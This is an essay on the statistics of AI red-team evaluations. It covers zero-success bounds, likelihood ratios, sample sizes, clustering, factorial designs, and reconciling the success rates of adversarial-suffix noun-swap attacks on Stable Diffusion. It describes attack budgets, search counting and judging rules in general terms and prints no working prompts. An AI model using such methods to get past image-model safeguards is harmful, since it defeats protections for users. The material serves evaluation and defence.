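A test that finds no successful attacks still limits how high the true success rate can be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives formulas for what such results can establish about language models. The formulas also apply to image models if the attempts are approximately independent.

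With no successes in n attempts, the one-sided 95% limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation on the right, called the rule of three, works well once n is larger than about 30. For 520 attempts, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. In an image example from Jin and colleagues, people confirmed no successes among 400 prompts for white-box attack B on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which limits the rate to about 0.75%. For a category with 50 prompts, zero successes would limit the rate only to 5.8%.

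An upper limit says little about how the result should change someone's beliefs. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable success rate p₁ and an acceptable one p₀. The likelihood ratio for a test with no successes is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds that the rate is unacceptable by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence. With 520 prompts, Λ₀ is about 0.07 for an unacceptable rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, so a clean result makes the higher rate much less plausible. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77, so a clean result barely changes the odds.

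To reduce the odds by at least a chosen factor τ, the test needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)].

When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, Kaur gets these sample sizes:

| What a result of zero should achieve | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at the unacceptable rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
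| Reduce the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Reduce the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur sets τ to 1/(L · O), where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01 and the last row applies.

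A single success also has a likelihood ratio. With r = p₀/p₁, it is

Λ₁ = (1/r) · [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹.

Kaur points out that a clean result, with no successful attacks, can be stronger evidence than a single successful attack. When 520 prompts are used to distinguish a 1% success rate from 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much information. Both results favour the lower rate, because about five successes would be expected at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. When the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single success favours the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54, and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

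Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites for language models, assuming a harm rate of 1%. The probability of detecting a 50% reduction in that rate ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model in a one-sided test. Yet seven of the eight suites had at least the 299 prompts needed to make it unlikely that a model with a 1% harm rate would produce no harmful outputs. A suite can therefore be large enough to put an upper bound on one model's success rate but too small to compare two models.

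The audit did not assess the quality of the prompts, because its calculations distinguished the suites only by size. Two suites also measure something else, since one tests mainly for excessive refusals and another uses multiple-choice questions. The conclusion about size still applies to image tests, and the 400 prompts of Jin and colleagues fall near the lower end of the range.

Kaur also argues that a high attack success rate doesn't make a failed attack informative. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure succeeds on an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on an acceptable one. The evidence from one failed attempt, in bits, is

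κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|.

One bit is a factor of two in the odds. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single failure gives 3.17 bits. If q₀ is instead 0.85, five failures give only 2.92 bits, because the attack usually succeeds on acceptable models too. An evaluator can estimate q₁ by running the attack on a model known to produce the target. Without this positive control, failure on a new model could just mean that the attack was badly set up. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that the evaluator already knows to be acceptable.

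All these formulas depend on counting attempts correctly. If an attack refines a prompt over 100 queries, each based on the previous results, Kaur counts the whole search as one trial. A second trial is independent only if the search starts again with no information from the first.

Grouping also makes a result of zero less informative. Suppose an attack produces ten images from each of 40 prompts, and none of the 400 succeeds. If the images were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.75%. If all ten images from a prompt always had the same outcome, there would be only 40 independent results and the limit would be 7.2%. For cases between these extremes, Kaur recommends modeling the grouping, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own chance of success. She warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula, which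 applies to whole numbers of independent trials.

Her example of a count with an unclear unit comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts but had sampled five responses per prompt. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so their share is unknown. The share of successful images is also unknown when an image paper uses ten images per prompt but reports only how many prompts succeeded.

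### A design that separates the factors

Larger samples make a comparison more precise but don't show which of several factors caused a difference in success rates. A factorial design tests every combination of the factors, so researchers can estimate each factor's effect while holding the others fixed.

An evaluator could take 100 pairs of sentences in both directions and attack each of the 200 directions on two models, with two algorithms and five searches per combination, for a total of 4,000 searches. Saving the best suffix after 25, 50 and 100 steps covers three step budgets without further searching, and generating five images from each saved suffix gives 60,000 images. Shahgir and colleagues ran at least 12,000 searches, and their whole study took around 500 hours on one graphics card, so this design is feasible for models of similar size.

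The evaluator can assign the model, algorithm and budget, but BSR and baseline distance difference depend on the sentences and the model. Choosing sentences from all four BSR and distance groups gives enough variation in both measures. The groups can't be perfectly balanced on two models at once, because a target that one model draws reliably may be difficult for the other.

A logistic regression can then estimate all the effects together:

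log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁·BSR + β₂·D + β₃·(BSR × D) + β₄·model + β₅·attack + β₆·log(budget) + u(prompt) + v(suffix) + w(seed).

Here p is the chance that one image counts as a success, and D is the baseline distance difference. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1. Exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 10% success rate to 18%, and a 50% success rate to 67%.

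The last three terms are random effects, which allow some prompts, suffixes and seeds to succeed more often than others for reasons the remaining terms don't capture. The prompt term has one value for each direction, so the regression doesn't treat 50 images of one swap as evidence about 50 swaps. Estimating a seed effect requires using the same seeds for many suffixes. If two models use latents of different shapes, the same seed gives them different noise, so each model needs its own set of seed effects.

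The product of BSR and D is in the model because the two measures may reinforce each other. The group averages that Shahgir and colleagues published give these odds ratios for a high BSR compared with a low one:

| Data | Odds ratio when D is negative | Odds ratio when D is positive | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-Pairs, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| HQ-Pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
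| COCO-Pairs, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

In all three rows, a high BSR helps more when D is negative. The evidence is modest, because the first two rows use the same sentences and the effect in the third is small. A regression on the original data could use the exact BSR values instead of splitting them at 0.9. Random error in the measured BSR would make its effect look weaker than it is, so BSR needs to be measured on enough images for each target, generated separately from those in the attack.

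More interactions may be necessary. If one algorithm works better on the first model and the other works better on the second, a single attack coefficient would average the two results and hide the difference. Adding every possible interaction would make the estimates too uncertain, so the evaluator should choose the important ones in advance.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses this kind of analysis for language models. It tested the same prompts with different modalities, with and without search, and over repeated runs. It then fitted logistic models with a random effect for each prompt, corrected its main tests for multiple comparisons and labelled the others exploratory. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows that such models can also estimate the difficulty of each item and how much variation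 comes from each source. In an attack study, the evaluator could use these estimates to decide what to add next. If most of the variation comes from prompts, new prompts will help more than extra images.

### Associations that may have another cause

Several published associations come from comparisons that changed more than one factor at once. The judge's errors could create part of the link between BSR and attack success, and differences between captions could explain part of the gap between word classes. Long prompts may seem to protect the original object partly because the attack changes a smaller share of the prompt.

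The association with the baseline distance difference could partly come from nouns that span several tokens, which shift the later words in the sentence. An evaluator could rule this out by using only single-token nouns. Difficult word classes may seem to need more critical tokens because some of their few successful attacks barely succeeded. Comparing suffixes with the same share of matching images would test this.

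Whether a regression should include a possible cause depends on the question. Suppose version 2.1 is easier to attack because it draws horses and swans better. If the regression includes BSR, the model coefficient shows whether version 2.1 is more vulnerable for targets that both versions draw equally well. Without BSR, it shows the total difference an attacker would encounter. Both are useful, but a paper has to specify which one it reports.

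An experiment that changes BSR directly can give stronger evidence of cause than a regression. An evaluator could fine-tune the denoising network on pictures of one target without changing the text encoder. This should raise the target's BSR but not change the baseline distance difference, which depends only on the encoder. If attacks on that target then succeeded more often and attacks on other targets did not, BSR would be a likely cause.

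The distance difference is easier to vary. If an evaluator attacks "a swan swimming in a lake" from sentences about a horse, a dog and a boat, the distance difference changes while the target and its BSR stay the same. The inputs also differ in how reliably the model draws them, so the evaluator needs to test many inputs for each target and measure each input's own BSR.

### Comparing 26% with 65%

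Two studies of the same kind of noun swap report average success rates of 26.4% and 65%. They differ in almost everything that affects the rate:

| | Shahgir and colleagues | Shahariar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Noun swaps | 50 hand-made pairs, in both directions | 100 pairs from 20 captions |
| Suffix length | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Candidate tokens per position | 5, according to the paper | 256 |
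| Judge | InstructBLIP | Difference between CLIP scores |
| Images that must match | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 7 |
| Searches | Each of ten counts separately | Any of five can succeed |
| Success rate | 26.4% | 65% |

Published figures are enough to test the last difference in method. Applying the any-of-five formula, 1 − (1 − p)⁵, to the four groups in HQ-Pairs gives:

| BSR of the target | Baseline distance difference | Directions | Rate per search | Any of five searches |
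|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Negative | 27 | 0.600 | 0.990 |
| High | Positive | 31 | 0.171 | 0.608 |
| Low | Negative | 23 | 0.174 | 0.615 |
| Low | Positive | 19 | 0.047 | 0.214 |

The weighted average is

(27 · 0.990 + 31 · 0.608 + 23 · 0.615 + 19 · 0.214) / 100 ≈ 0.64.

The counting rule alone could therefore explain the gap between the two studies. Counting the first study's attacks the way Shahariar and colleagues did could raise its rate from 26% to about 64%, compared with 65% in the second study.

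The same calculation gives 59% for HQ-Pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which shares its text encoder with version 1.5, and 60% for COCO-Pairs on version 2.1. The HQ-Pairs result is closer to the second study in model, and the COCO-Pairs result is closer in source of captions. Both recalculated rates are only a little lower.

All three recalculated figures are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that every direction in a group has the same chance of success. Extra searches help little if a direction nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Suppose the chances within each HQ-Pairs group follow a Beta distribution. If differences between directions account for 10% of the variation in outcomes within the groups, the 64% figure falls to 59%. At 20% it falls to 54%, and at 50% to 43%. If every direction always succeeds or always fails, extra searches make no difference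 and the rate stays at 26.4%.

A recalculated rate of 54% would leave a gap of 11 points to explain, but the 65% is itself uncertain. Its standard error would be nearly five points if the 100 pairs were independent, and almost 11 points if the five pairs from each caption always succeeded or failed together. Longer suffixes and a wider choice of tokens may also have helped the second attack, while its requirement of four matching images out of seven would have made it harder for weak suffixes to succeed. These effects could partly cancel out, so the close match between 64% and 65% doesn't prove that the attacks are equally strong.

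Working backwards from the 65% gives a range for the second study's success rate per search. If every pair had the same chance, the rate would be

1 − (1 − 0.65)^(1/5) ≈ 0.19.

If each pair always succeeded or always failed, the success rate of a single search would be 0.65. The first study's 26.4% lies within this range. Shahariar and colleagues could narrow the range without generating new images by reporting the outcome of each of the five searches per pair. Comparing the two models would still require using the same sentences, suffix length, judge and image rule for both.

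### What a paper needs to report

Most of the missing information already exists when a study ends. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about advanced language models and found only one measure of harm with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents reported how strongly the outcomes within a group were correlated. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the quantity of interest before measuring it, and reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. For a success rate on image generators, others can reuse the result if the paper reports:

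- **Goal and success rule.** What must appear in the image, what must be absent, and how the judge should treat mixtures and other unclear cases.
- **Model.** The exact version, text encoder, sampler, number of steps, guidance scale and image size. For a hosted service, also the date, the access route, any adjustable safety settings and whether the service rewrites prompts.
- **Prompts.** The source, the selection rules, the number of prompts, and how many captions or templates they come from. The paper should also say whether the attack was tuned on the test prompts.
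- **Attack and budget.** The attacker's access, the number of tokens that can change, any banned words, and the search steps, queries, images and restarts for each goal.
- **Attempts and counting rule.** The number of searches per goal and images per search, how seeds were chosen, and how the separate verdicts become one success. Blocked prompts need their own count and a stated place in the denominator.
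- **Exact counts.** The numerator and denominator in the same unit, such as images, suffixes or goals. "264 of 1,000 suffixes, covering 100 directions from 50 pairs" is much more useful than "26.4%".
- **Controls.** The BSR, the no-attack rate with the same number of tries, and a random control with the same budget. A claim based on few or no successes also needs a model on which the attack is known to work.
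- **Judge.** The version, instructions and threshold, with true and false positive rates for each model and attack, and the number of human labels behind them.
- **Uncertainty.** An interval that accounts for repeated images and related prompts, the estimated intra-cluster correlation, and the smallest difference the study was designed to detect. The paper should distinguish planned comparisons from ones chosen after seeing the results.
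- **Individual results.** One row per image, with codes for its goal, caption, suffix, search and seed, plus the filter decisions, the judge's verdict and any human label. For prohibited content, researchers can publish these rows without the working prompts or the images, and others could still recalculate the rate under a different counting rule.
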